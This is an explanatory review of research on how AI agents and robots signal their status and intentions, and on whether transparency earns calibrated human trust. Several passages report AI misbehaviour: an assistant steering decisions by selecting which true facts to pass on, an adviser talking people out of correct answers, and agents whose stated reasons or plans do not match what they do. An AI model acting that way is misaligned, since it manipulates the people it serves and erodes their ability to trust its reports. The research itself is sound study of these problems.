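# How AI teammates can signal their status and intentions, and whether people trust them for it

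## What does it mean for an AI teammate to signal its status and intentions?

In human-agent teamwork, people share work with a robot or a software agent, a program that takes its own actions toward a goal someone has given it. Airline pilots have done such work for decades. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) recalled that flight management systems, the computers that guide an airliner along its planned route, often baffled pilots at the highest levels of automation. Pilots wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

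Those pilots lacked signals. A signal is anything an agent says, shows or does that lets a person infer its state, ability or goals. It may be deliberate, like a progress bar, or incidental, like a long pause before an answer, and it may mislead. Some signals concern the agent's status, which includes what it is doing, how far it has got, what it can do and whether it is in trouble. Others concern its intentions, which are the goal it is pursuing and the actions it will take next. Good signals may lead colleagues to trust an agent, whether or not it deserves that trust.

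### Joint activity

*Ten Challenges* starts from how people work together. It defines joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other. What each party does has to depend on what the other does, so two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet. That example comes from *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a longer account by four of the same five authors. According to *Ten Challenges*, the parties must meet four requirements for joint activity to work.

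Teammates must first agree to work together, though the agreement is usually unspoken. Klein and colleagues call it the Basic Compact. It commits each party to give up some short-term convenience for the shared work, to repair misunderstandings, and to tell the others before dropping out. In their example, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car in his own. If Alice has agreed to lead, she drives more slowly and passes up the shorter but more complicated route. If Bob is not sure that she agreed, he may see her turn down several side streets, conclude that she is lost and leave, while she circles back to look for him. Her turns are a signal in either case, but Bob can interpret them correctly only if he knows what she has agreed to do.

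The parties must also be predictable to each other, so that each can plan around what the other will do. They must be directable, so that each can change what the other is doing when conditions change. And they need common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Common ground lets a relay runner shout "stick" and have the runner ahead put a hand back for the baton. In an operation that Klein and colleagues describe, a senior anaesthetist returned partway through, looked at the monitors and remarked that the patient's heart was beating fast. The resident replied that this was better than slow. That was enough for the senior doctor to realise that the heart rate had dropped and the resident's treatment had pushed it temporarily too high. Klein and colleagues stress that common ground is a process of testing and repairing what people believe about each other's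 knowledge, and that it decays if nobody attends to it.

The fifth of the ten challenges applies this to machines: agents must make the relevant aspects of their status and intentions obvious to their teammates, including their targets, capacities, changes and upcoming actions. People need this more from a machine than from a person, because they can often understand a human colleague by asking what they would do in the same position, but this usually fails with a machine. The challenge also conflicts with the common design advice that good automation should be barely noticeable. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that users should be able to see what automated agents are doing and will do next, and to redirect them. *Ten Challenges* adds that the more an agent adapts to its users, the less predictable it may become, so progress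 in capability can increase the need for signals.

In 2004 Klein and colleagues saw no automation, existing or on the horizon, that could enter fully into a Basic Compact, and they compared the agents they hoped for to a young child or a novice on a team. Agents built on language models have since come closer, because they can hold long conversations, keep a goal across many steps and explain themselves in ordinary sentences. Yet Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that fluent interaction does not by itself establish shared understanding. An agent can give a plausible account of what a person wants, then fail to keep to it later or to revise it when the evidence changes. If so, present agents can talk as if they share common ground with people, but they do only some of the work of maintaining it that Klein and colleagues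 had in mind.

### Three limits on signalling

It would be easy to read the fifth challenge as a call to show everything. Three of the others count against that reading.

One requirement is that the receiver can interpret the signal. *Ten Challenges* applies this to agents, which should understand what a human colleague's pauses or rapid pacing mean. People must also be able to interpret an agent's signals, because every participant reads signals through a model of the others. Recent evidence suggests that a signal can improve the work without helping the person understand the agent. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distilled 14 principles from 106 papers, including the principle that an agent's intent should be transparent. One study behind that principle found that structured communication of plans increased users' understanding. Another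 found that implicit communication could improve the result of a task while leaving users with a poorer grasp of what the agent was doing.

Attention is the next constraint. *Ten Challenges* gives another aviation example, in which ice on a wing makes the lift uneven and the autopilot compensates without showing that it is doing so. The crew may notice nothing until the autopilot is close to the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over late or unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to sound too early, and therefore too often, or too late to help. The crew needs to know when a function is in difficulty but has not yet failed, and recognizing that takes judgement about the situation. People face the same problem with each other. *Ten Challenges* reports a first-hand observation of an army exercise in which a brigade commander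 called one of his staff because the shared display did not show whether that person had noticed an important change.

Producing signals, reading them and monitoring one another also take time and energy from the work, and the tenth challenge is for every team member to keep that effort low. In the literature on current agents, Zhu and colleagues find that too much explanation makes people less efficient, too little erodes trust, and users tolerate non-urgent interruptions poorly. Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated approval requests burden users, and that handing a decision to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

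The word "pertinent" is important in the fifth challenge because what is pertinent depends on what the person has to decide. Very often, they are deciding how far to trust the agent, and so whether to leave it alone, check its work or step in.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition of trust most used in this field, which is a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The question of trust therefore arises only when something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's work or advice, whether they accept, check or reject it. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Other factors affect the later links, so an operator may trust a system and still not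 use it because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so isn't worth the effort.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an older definition, meant for trust between people at work. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes this from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees stop bringing bad news. Similarly, an AI agent could meet the fifth challenge by making its status and next actions obvious, yet what it revealed might be a good reason not to trust it.

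An agent's trustworthiness is its actual ability, reliability and honesty, whatever anyone believes about them. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of those qualities, and this judgement is what influences trust. Mayer and colleagues add a second influence, propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that matters most before a person knows anything about the other party. Two people can therefore see the same signals from the same agent and trust it to different degrees.

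Both too much and too little trust in automation have done damage. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the agent is in the task at hand. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) traces the idea to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that human supervisors must learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly.

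Besides a correct overall level of trust, Lee and See ask for resolution and specificity. Resolution means that large differences in what an agent can do produce large differences in trust. Specificity means that a person trusts some functions of a system more than others, and trusts the same function less when conditions make it unreliable. Both are harder to achieve when an agent's abilities vary widely from task to task, because a single impression of the agent, however accurate on average, will be wrong much of the time.

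### What people judge

People consider several things when they judge trustworthiness, and Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of proposals to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Benevolence is the wish to do that person good, apart from any profit in it. Lee and See use a parallel set for automation: performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it operates, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). The first two columns below show how Lee and See match the two sets, and the last column gives examples of signals an agent could offer on each point.

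| For automation | For people | What a colleague needs to know | Signals that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | Can it do this job, in these conditions? | Past success rate, progress reports, stated confidence, a warning that it is near its limits |
| Process | Integrity | Is it working in an acceptable way? | Reasons for a recommendation, the factors it weighed, a record of the steps it took |
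| Purpose | Benevolence | What is it trying to achieve, and for whom? | A statement of its goal, its planned next actions, an account of what its designers built it to do |

Designers have concentrated on the first two rows, performance and process. Cancro and colleagues found seven kinds of extra information that an agent can attach to a recommendation. Some concern performance, such as "correct N times out of 10 in cases similar to this one", or a stated confidence of 67%, which helps only if the agent is right about 67% of the time when it states that confidence. Others concern process, such as the inputs that most influenced a result or the change in an input that would have reversed it. The kind closest to purpose is a short rationale, such as "I am going to collect red resources because you are low on red resources". This gives a reason and a next action but doesn't show whose interests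 the agent serves in general. Schemes that grade an agent's transparency by whether it shows its plans, reasons and predicted results also mix these bases.

The comparison with people is also weakest in the third row. Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition for a party that others perceive as acting by its own volition. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, note that machines plainly have ability, but people may not see some agents as having integrity or benevolence at all. Lee and See address this problem by locating purpose in the designers' intent, which works well for an autopilot but less well for an assistant that negotiates, writes and chooses what to report. Mirsky and colleagues describe the risk that such an assistant can steer a decision by selecting information, even when every fact it passes on is true, so knowing the designers' intent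 is not enough to know what the system is doing in a given conversation.

People also infer one of the three judgements from another. They see good performance and infer a sound process, or learn what a system is for and infer that it will perform well. Lee and See think designs that support correct inferences of this kind should produce more appropriate trust. Drawing on research about trust between people, they also expect trust with only one basis to be volatile, and trust based on an understanding of motives to be more stable than trust based on reliability alone. If the person has misread the motives, though, that stability could make misplaced trust harder to correct.

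### Measuring trust

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. A typical questionnaire, printed in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), has people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7 after each task, including "I am wary of the system", "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, McGrath and colleagues validated a twelve-item scale for current AI applications and derived a three-item version from it. Scores on both changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on it, which is decent evidence that such scales measure something real. Still, they tend to combine several things. The statements quoted above cover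 both a judgement about the system (dependability) and a state of the person (wariness). *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* similarly criticizes many questionnaires for mixing trust as an attitude with trust as an intention.

Researchers can instead measure trust by watching what people do. In the most common set-up, a person answers a question, receives the agent's advice and may then revise the answer. Researchers count how often the final answer agrees with the advice, or how often the person switches. Other studies use games from economics. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) gave each participant 100 points, worth money, and let them choose how many to send to an AI. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the AI decided how much to return. A participant who sent 40 points gave the AI 120, and came out ahead only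 if it returned more than 40. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so the amount they sent served as a measure of trust with money at stake. The study also asked people directly how much they trusted the AI.

Trust questionnaires and behaviour often agree, but not reliably. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one experiment that found a strong relation between the two and others in which they diverged, which one research team called the "trust reliance paradox". Circumstances explain part of the divergence. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but used it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. The two measures may also track different parts of trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), only trust in the AI's competence predicted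 whether people followed it, and that effect was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = .04). A questionnaire that combines competence, warmth and good intentions into one score could easily miss that effect.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants' ratings of an AI adviser diverged from its influence on their answers. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with the adviser. It argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer, on a question that the participant had got right with high confidence. Participants who never learned the correct answers rated the two kinds of adviser differently for deceptiveness. But in the fifth conversation, the adviser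 that had always been right persuaded 38% of them and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Even a perfect measure of trust, by either method, would not show whether the trust was deserved. Suppose an agent gives ten pieces of advice on questions with two possible answers, and seven are right. Ann accepts all ten. Ben accepts only the seven that are right. Carl also accepts seven, but he accepts all three wrong ones and rejects three of the right ones.

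| | Right advice accepted (of 7) | Wrong advice accepted (of 3) | Share of advice accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Ben | 7 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Carl | 4 | 3 | 70% | 6 |

Ann scores highest on trust, and would probably report the most trust on a questionnaire too. Her three errors are over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong output. Ben shows calibrated trust, accepting the agent's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Carl accepts the same share of advice as Ben but makes twice as many errors as Ann. Three are from over-reliance and three from under-reliance, the rejection of correct output. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that rates of agreement and switching cannot show whether reliance was appropriate. The researcher also has to know which advice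 was right.

Ben's record could still make him look better than he is. If he already knew all ten answers, he would have produced the same row without using the agent. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter scoring method that then excludes every question on which the person's first answer matched the advice. It counts how often people switched from a wrong first answer to follow correct advice, and how often they kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice.

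Accepting everything may be reasonable for Ann. Suppose she knows that the agent is right 70% of the time, can't tell when it is wrong, and would do worse on her own. If she accepted seven of the ten pieces of advice at random, to match the agent's record, she would on average accept 4.9 right ones and reject 0.9 wrong ones, for 5.8 correct answers. By accepting all ten, she gets seven. Cancro and colleagues make the same point about an agent with 99% accuracy in testing, since a person can't tell from that figure whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong. To move from Ann's row to Ben's, a person needs either independent knowledge of the task or a signal that differs between the seven right pieces of advice and the three wrong ones.

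In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation were in much the same position as Ann. They took the adviser's record into account. In the fifth conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. But the advice in that conversation was wrong in both groups, so the adviser most often talked people out of a correct answer when they had the most reason to trust it.

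## Do people trust an agent more when it shows its plans, reasons and predictions?

People tend to report more trust in an agent that shows what it is doing than in one that works silently. Also showing its reasons and predictions sometimes increases that trust, but not always. The effect depends largely on what people can do with the information and how busy they are when they get it.

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much an agent lets people see of its actions, reasons and expected results. Transparency could help someone like Ann, who couldn't tell the agent's wrong advice from its right advice. If the agent had given its reasons, she might have spotted the wrong advice by noticing a bad reason.

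### The SAT model

Many of the experiments are designed around the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, repeats Endsley's example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, works out their purpose from their position, and judges how likely they are to attack.

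The SAT model sets out what an agent should tell people about itself to support each of these levels. The messages below are invented examples for a hospital delivery robot.

| SAT level | What the agent shows | What the robot might report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | "I am taking blood samples to the laboratory by the east corridor." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | "I chose the east corridor because the west lift is out of order." |
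| 3 | The outcome it predicts | "I expect to arrive at 10:40, five minutes before the samples are due." |
| 3, with uncertainty | How sure it is of that prediction | "I could be ten minutes late, because I can't tell how busy the east lift is." |

Each message helps someone who knows something different or has a different decision to make. A nurse who knows that cleaners have closed the east corridor needs only the first message to redirect the robot. A porter who saw an engineer repair the west lift this morning needs the second. The laboratory needs the third and fourth to decide whether to hold a place for the samples.

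The original model included uncertainty in level 3, but later experimenters often tested it as a separate addition. Most also made the levels cumulative, so people who saw predictions saw the plan and the reasons too. The model doesn't require this. As Bhaskara notes, its designers accepted that a person short of time might need only the proposed action and the predicted result.

In a later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen and colleagues (2018) extended the model to cover communication in both directions. People would also share their goals, reasons and predictions with the agent, and each side would keep track of who was responsible for which part of the work. Most experiments so far have tested only communication from agent to person.

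### Operators of unmanned vehicles

The best-known early result is favourable. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had students play the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one. In three missions out of eight, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Participants received this information as messages, so they could catch the agent's mistakes by checking its recommendation against them.

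Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the agent gave only its recommended plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The middle level added the factors behind the recommendation, including the vehicles' speed and coverage. The highest level added the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

Participants accepted the agent's correct recommendations 87% of the time when the screen showed its reasons, which Bhaskara puts at 11 percentage points more than when it showed only the plan. When the screen also showed uncertainty, the figure was 89%, which was not reliably different. Ann would have scored 100% on this measure, so it means little without the rate at which participants rejected incorrect recommendations. The 2018 review reports that participants were also best at telling correct from incorrect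 recommendations at the highest level of transparency. In this experiment, transparency made people behave more like Ben, without lengthening their response times or adding to their workload.

Chen and colleagues describe how this can work. Suppose an agent says that its plan accounts for constraints x, y and z. The operator has seen an intelligence report that the agent hasn't, and knows that z no longer matters. Because the agent listed its constraints, the operator can see that the plan is worse than it needs to be and tell the agent to ignore z and plan again.

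According to Bhaskara, participants reported more trust only when the agent showed its uncertainty, although this hardly changed what they did with its correct recommendations. Showing reasons had changed how they used those recommendations but did not raise their trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that showing uncertainty raises trust because people come to trust the agent to signal its own limits.

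That effect has not replicated well. Stowers and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a slightly different interface, and separated uncertainty from other predictions. The 2018 review reports that participants again performed best when they saw everything, and that their trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose at the higher levels, but that they took longer to respond. Bhaskara adds that Stowers's participants found the interface less usable once it included uncertainty, whereas Mercado's had found theirs more usable.

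Selkowitz and colleagues tested a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four versions of a display to monitor the robot while also watching for threats. They trusted the robot most when the display showed its plans, reasons and predictions but not its uncertainty (η² = .097, so the version of the display accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in trust). Trust fell slightly when the display also showed uncertainty, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), which Selkowitz and Stowers co-wrote, likewise concludes from two studies that transparency raised trust only to a degree, and that showing uncertainty did not raise it further.

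It isn't clear that people should trust an agent more when it shows its plans, reasons and predictions. If an agent honestly shows how certain it is, trust ought to fall when it is unsure and rise when it is sure. A trust rating taken after a block of missions averages over both, so it could stay the same even if the display worked perfectly. A better test is whether people step in at the right moments. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, cite a driving study by Kunze and colleagues that tested this. Drivers who saw a simulated heartbeat showing how certain an automated car was took over significantly faster before a collision than drivers who didn't.

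Bhaskara compared five early studies and found that showing operators an agent's reasons generally improved their performance, that adding further information sometimes worsened it, and that the results for trust were inconsistent. Part of the inconsistency comes from comparing unlike studies. Her "high transparency" category covered a prediction of resource use in one study, a note about uncertainty in another and the age of a report in a third. The tasks differed too. In three of the studies people accepted or rejected a recommended plan, while in the Selkowitz study they mainly monitored a robot. An average across these studies would depend heavily on which ones it included.

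### When trust and performance diverge

The study that used the age of a report poses the biggest problem for judging transparency by the trust it produces. The 2018 review describes two experiments by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while handling several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. One group received only the recommendation, a second also received the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received both and the age of the information, such as one hour.

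In the first experiment, participants knew about the original route but had no information about the alternative. Those who got only the agent's reason chose routes better and were less complacent, meaning they were less likely to accept its suggestions without enough scrutiny. Those who also got the age of the report did about as badly as those who got no reason. The two groups that performed worse also reported more trust in RoboLeader, so designers choosing between the three versions by a trust questionnaire would have rejected the best one.

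Chen and colleagues think the age of the report hurt because it was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has since cleared or thickened, and busy people may not stop to work out which. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and reasons no longer helped overall. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when RoboLeader gave reasons, but not when it gave none. Reasons probably help most when they add a fact that the person lacks and can interpret at once.

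*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) found a similar split. Its 180 participants played a simple video game in which they defended cities from missiles, some heading for a city and others harmless. In some sessions they could use an aiming agent that made the right decision 80% of the time. Each of six groups of 30 saw a different visual aid, with two aids for each SAT level.

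The table covers sessions in which participants aimed for themselves with only the visual aid. The performance score combines the share of dangerous missiles a participant hit with the share of their hits that were on dangerous missiles. The change in score is relative to a session with no help. Participants rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 7.

| Visual aid | SAT level | Change in performance score | Trust |
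|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes that mark threats and non-threats | 1 | −0.04 | 3.25 |
| Numbers that rank the targets | 1 | +0.05 | 3.72 |
| Squares that grow with a target's priority | 2 | +0.04 | 4.27 |
| Lines that show where each missile is heading | 2 | +0.04 | 4.75 |
| A path through the targets in the agent's planned order | 3 | −0.08 | 4.05 |
| A graph of current performance | 3 | +0.01 | 4.30 |

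Daronnat and colleagues conclude that level 1 did most for performance and level 2 most for trust. Their figures support a weaker claim. The largest gain did come from a level 1 aid, but the other level 1 aid left participants slightly worse off than no help at all, so the design of a display mattered at least as much as its level. Trust was a poor guide to usefulness. People trusted the performance graph more than the ranking numbers, although the graph hardly helped them. The lines that showed where missiles were heading did well on both counts, perhaps because they let participants judge the threat for themselves. (In sessions with the aiming agent, the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which of two aids people trusted more, so that comparison is best set aside.)

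### Progress updates from a robot teammate

In the studies above, people mostly read a display or judged a recommendation. A robot that shares a job with someone can also volunteer information as it works, and there is fairly good evidence that people trust it more when it does.

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) paired 72 people with a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each person and the robot searched nine areas for victims and carried them to safety in a set order. There were four versions of the robot. One stayed silent unless it needed the person's help. Another announced what it was doing and what it had found, with messages such as "Moving to X". A third also gave reasons. For example, it told the person to pick up a victim because the robot was forbidden to carry critically injured adults.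 The fourth was adaptive. It generally gave each reason only once, and in the final five minutes it sent only the most important messages.

Each participant rated their trust after two tasks, which gave 144 ratings in all. When these are ranked from lowest to highest, the silent robot's ratings have an average rank of 33, compared with 85 for the robot that announced its actions, 84 for the one that added reasons and 88 for the adaptive one. Participants trusted the robot much more when it communicated, but adding reasons made no further difference.

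The reasons did have other effects. When participants found victims, those with the explaining robot left more of them for it to carry than those with the silent robot did. When the human and robot depended heavily on each other, only participants with the explaining robot knew significantly more about their robot's behaviour than those with the silent robot did. Verhagen and colleagues measured this knowledge by pausing the task and asking questions such as where the robot was and which victims it couldn't carry. They found no evidence that the extra messages increased workload.

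All four robots followed the same rules of behaviour, so the differences in trust came from what they communicated. The extra trust may have been justified, since RescueBot was slow but dependable, and people may have trusted the silent version too little because they couldn't see what it was doing. But the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted a robot just as much if it had announced bad decisions in the same steady manner.

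Updates may also affect how people work with each other. Eloy and colleagues put 38 students in teams of two, each with an AI agent, to study past crimes on a map of Denver and decide where to place crime-prevention resources. The agent's transparency and reliability both affected trust in it, and its explanations did not make the task more mentally demanding. When the agent communicated less, the two students also trusted each other less and the team was less cohesive.

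An agent has the most reason to send an unprompted message when it departs from what people expect. In *The Journey or the Destination*, 82 people went on a virtual military mission with a robot after training on how it would reach its goal. Trust fell when the robot left the planned path without explanation, but held steady when it explained the change, with no increase in workload. The experimenters also varied whether the new route turned out better or worse than the plan, and the outcome affected trust in much the same way with and without an explanation. So an explanation seems to protect trust about equally well whether the robot's decision was good or bad. This helps a team that would otherwise give up on a sound robot the first time it surprised them, but it could also lead people to keep trusting a robot with poor judgement.

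Explanations of this kind may help people make decisions as well as reassure them. *Transparency in HRI* (2021) had a robot triage someone arriving at a hospital with suspected Covid-19. The robot's errors affected trust, but how much depended on how transparent the interaction was. Participants also made better-informed decisions about their health when transparency was high.

### The cost in attention

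Transparency didn't increase workload in most of these experiments, including those with Mercado's operators, the robotic mule and RescueBot. One exception, cited in the 2018 review, is a study by Helldin and colleagues. In that study, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and the classification of targets, but it also increased workload and slowed decisions.

The clearest evidence of a downside comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues. They tested 24 army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four jobs at once in a simple simulator: watching for warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on target with a joystick and balancing fuel between tanks. When a model of their workload predicted that they were close to overload,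 an automated system could take over one of the jobs.

Each aviator flew four sessions, one for each combination of two design choices. The system either displayed its state and reasons or hid them, and it either took over a job itself or suggested doing so and left the decision to the aviator. Vogl and colleagues expected the transparent display to lower workload, improve situation awareness and raise trust.

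Showing the system's reasoning raised aviators' workload (p = .002, η² = .35). Aviators also scored higher on comprehension and projection when the system hid its reasoning (p = .005), although levels 2 and 3 of the SAT model should support these two kinds of awareness. Trust did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = .098). Aviators trusted the system more when they could accept or decline its offer to take over a job (p = .002). They also relied on it more appropriately and spent less time checking on a job once the system had it. These aviators gained more from being able to direct the agent, in the sense Klein and colleagues use for joint activity, than from seeing its reasoning.

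This result probably differs from Mercado's because the tasks were different. Mercado's operators had to choose between two plans, and the agent's reasons were part of the information they needed to choose. The aviators had no spare attention, and looking at the automation's panel meant looking away from the fuel tanks. An experiment with 24 people and a low-fidelity simulator can't safely be generalized to every cockpit, let alone to office work. But the result is evidence against the assumption that people can simply ignore information they don't need.

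Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the automation's reasoning by default in demanding flight, and showing it on request or during certain phases. Eloy and colleagues report similar advice from Miller, who argues that agents should explain themselves briefly while a team is in action and in detail in the review afterwards. RescueBot's adaptive version followed a similar policy, and its partners trusted it as much as they trusted the robot that explained everything.

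### Trust from reliability and trust from transparency

People can also come to trust an agent without seeing its reasoning, because it keeps being right. An experiment by Hussein and colleagues (2020), summarised by Eloy and colleagues, compared trust based on reliability with trust based on transparency. Participants worked with a simulated swarm of drones that made recommendations. When their trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability, they relied on it more and rejected fewer of its recommendations overall. When it came mainly from transparency, they rejected more of the bad recommendations and did better at the task.

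An adviser's reasons can show which of its current recommendations is bad, because they differ from one recommendation to the next. A good record doesn't, which is how an adviser with a perfect record could mislead participants in the study by Jones and colleagues.

This advantage has a condition attached. A stated reason helps someone reject bad advice only if it looks worse when the advice is bad. In the military simulations it often did, because the experimenters had planted a fact elsewhere that contradicted the agent's plan. Agents built on language models write fluent, orderly plans for almost any request, so a flawed plan may look no worse than a sound one. (Whether the reasons that such systems give for a single answer are their real reasons is a further problem, taken up later with explanations.)

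### Reviewing the plans of language-model agents

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people can tell a correct plan from a flawed one. They gave 248 people an assistant that first wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation, with one action for each main step. Participants worked through six tasks, three with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. After the planning stage, they said whether they trusted that the plan could lead to a correct outcome.

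Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither and so had only the plan's text to judge by. The share who trusted each plan is calculated from the calibration scores that He and colleagues report.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
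|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so reading the plans barely helped them tell which were sound. He and colleagues count trust as calibrated when a person trusts a correct plan or distrusts a flawed one. By that measure, this group's trust was calibrated 51% of the time, while someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 50%. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

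The measure is somewhat harsh, because people who trusted the flawed plan for the credit card payment were not far wrong about the outcome. The assistant usually got the right result from it. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, so even a perfect judge of plans would have been misled. An agent can state its intentions accurately in a plan and still fail to carry them out.

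Being able to edit the plans did not help people judge them. Of the 121 participants who could make changes, 104 edited at least one plan, and their trust was no better calibrated than other people's. In the currency plan, the assistant had put both exchanges into one step and so would carry out only one. Editing raised that plan's success rate only from zero to between 10% and 13%. Editing also damaged plans that had been correct. For the alarms, success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and the assistant then carried it out alone. Editing made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating, and left people less confident in the plan.

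Supervising the actions helped slightly more than editing the plan. It raised success on the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%, because some participants noticed that the itinerary was wrong and corrected it. It did not improve participants' judgement of whether the final result was right.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those in use now, so its success rates are a poor guide to current agents. People may well still struggle to spot flawed plans, because better agents produce fewer of them, which gives people less practice and less reason to look. The experiment didn't test this. It also used short tasks and paid online participants who had nothing at stake beyond a small bonus.

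He and colleagues suggest two changes to what the agent shows. It could put the action it expects to take beside each step of the plan, so that someone reading the currency plan would see two exchanges in the text but only one in the actions. It could also run the whole task in simulation first, so that people can use both the plan and the result to decide whether they need to step in.

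## Can a robot show what it intends by how it moves?

People working beside a robot can often tell from its movement what it is reaching for or which way it will turn, without looking away at a display. How early they can tell depends on the robot's path, and the most efficient path is often not the clearest.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of movement that are easy to confuse. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. If its hand goes straight there, the movement is predictable, but for the first part of the reach it could just as well be heading for the left bottle. If the hand swings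 out to the right first, the goal is clear sooner, but the movement looks odd to someone who already knew the goal.

The efficient movement that people expect from a robot can also be the one that shows its intention most clearly. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a robot in a corridor, where the efficient path to one end can't be mistaken for a path to the other.

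### How an observer infers a goal

The model behind legible movement comes from psychology, where experiments suggest that people, including infants, interpret behaviour as an efficient means to some goal. An observer who has seen part of a movement can estimate how much of a detour it would be on the way to each possible goal, and judge a goal less likely the longer the detour.

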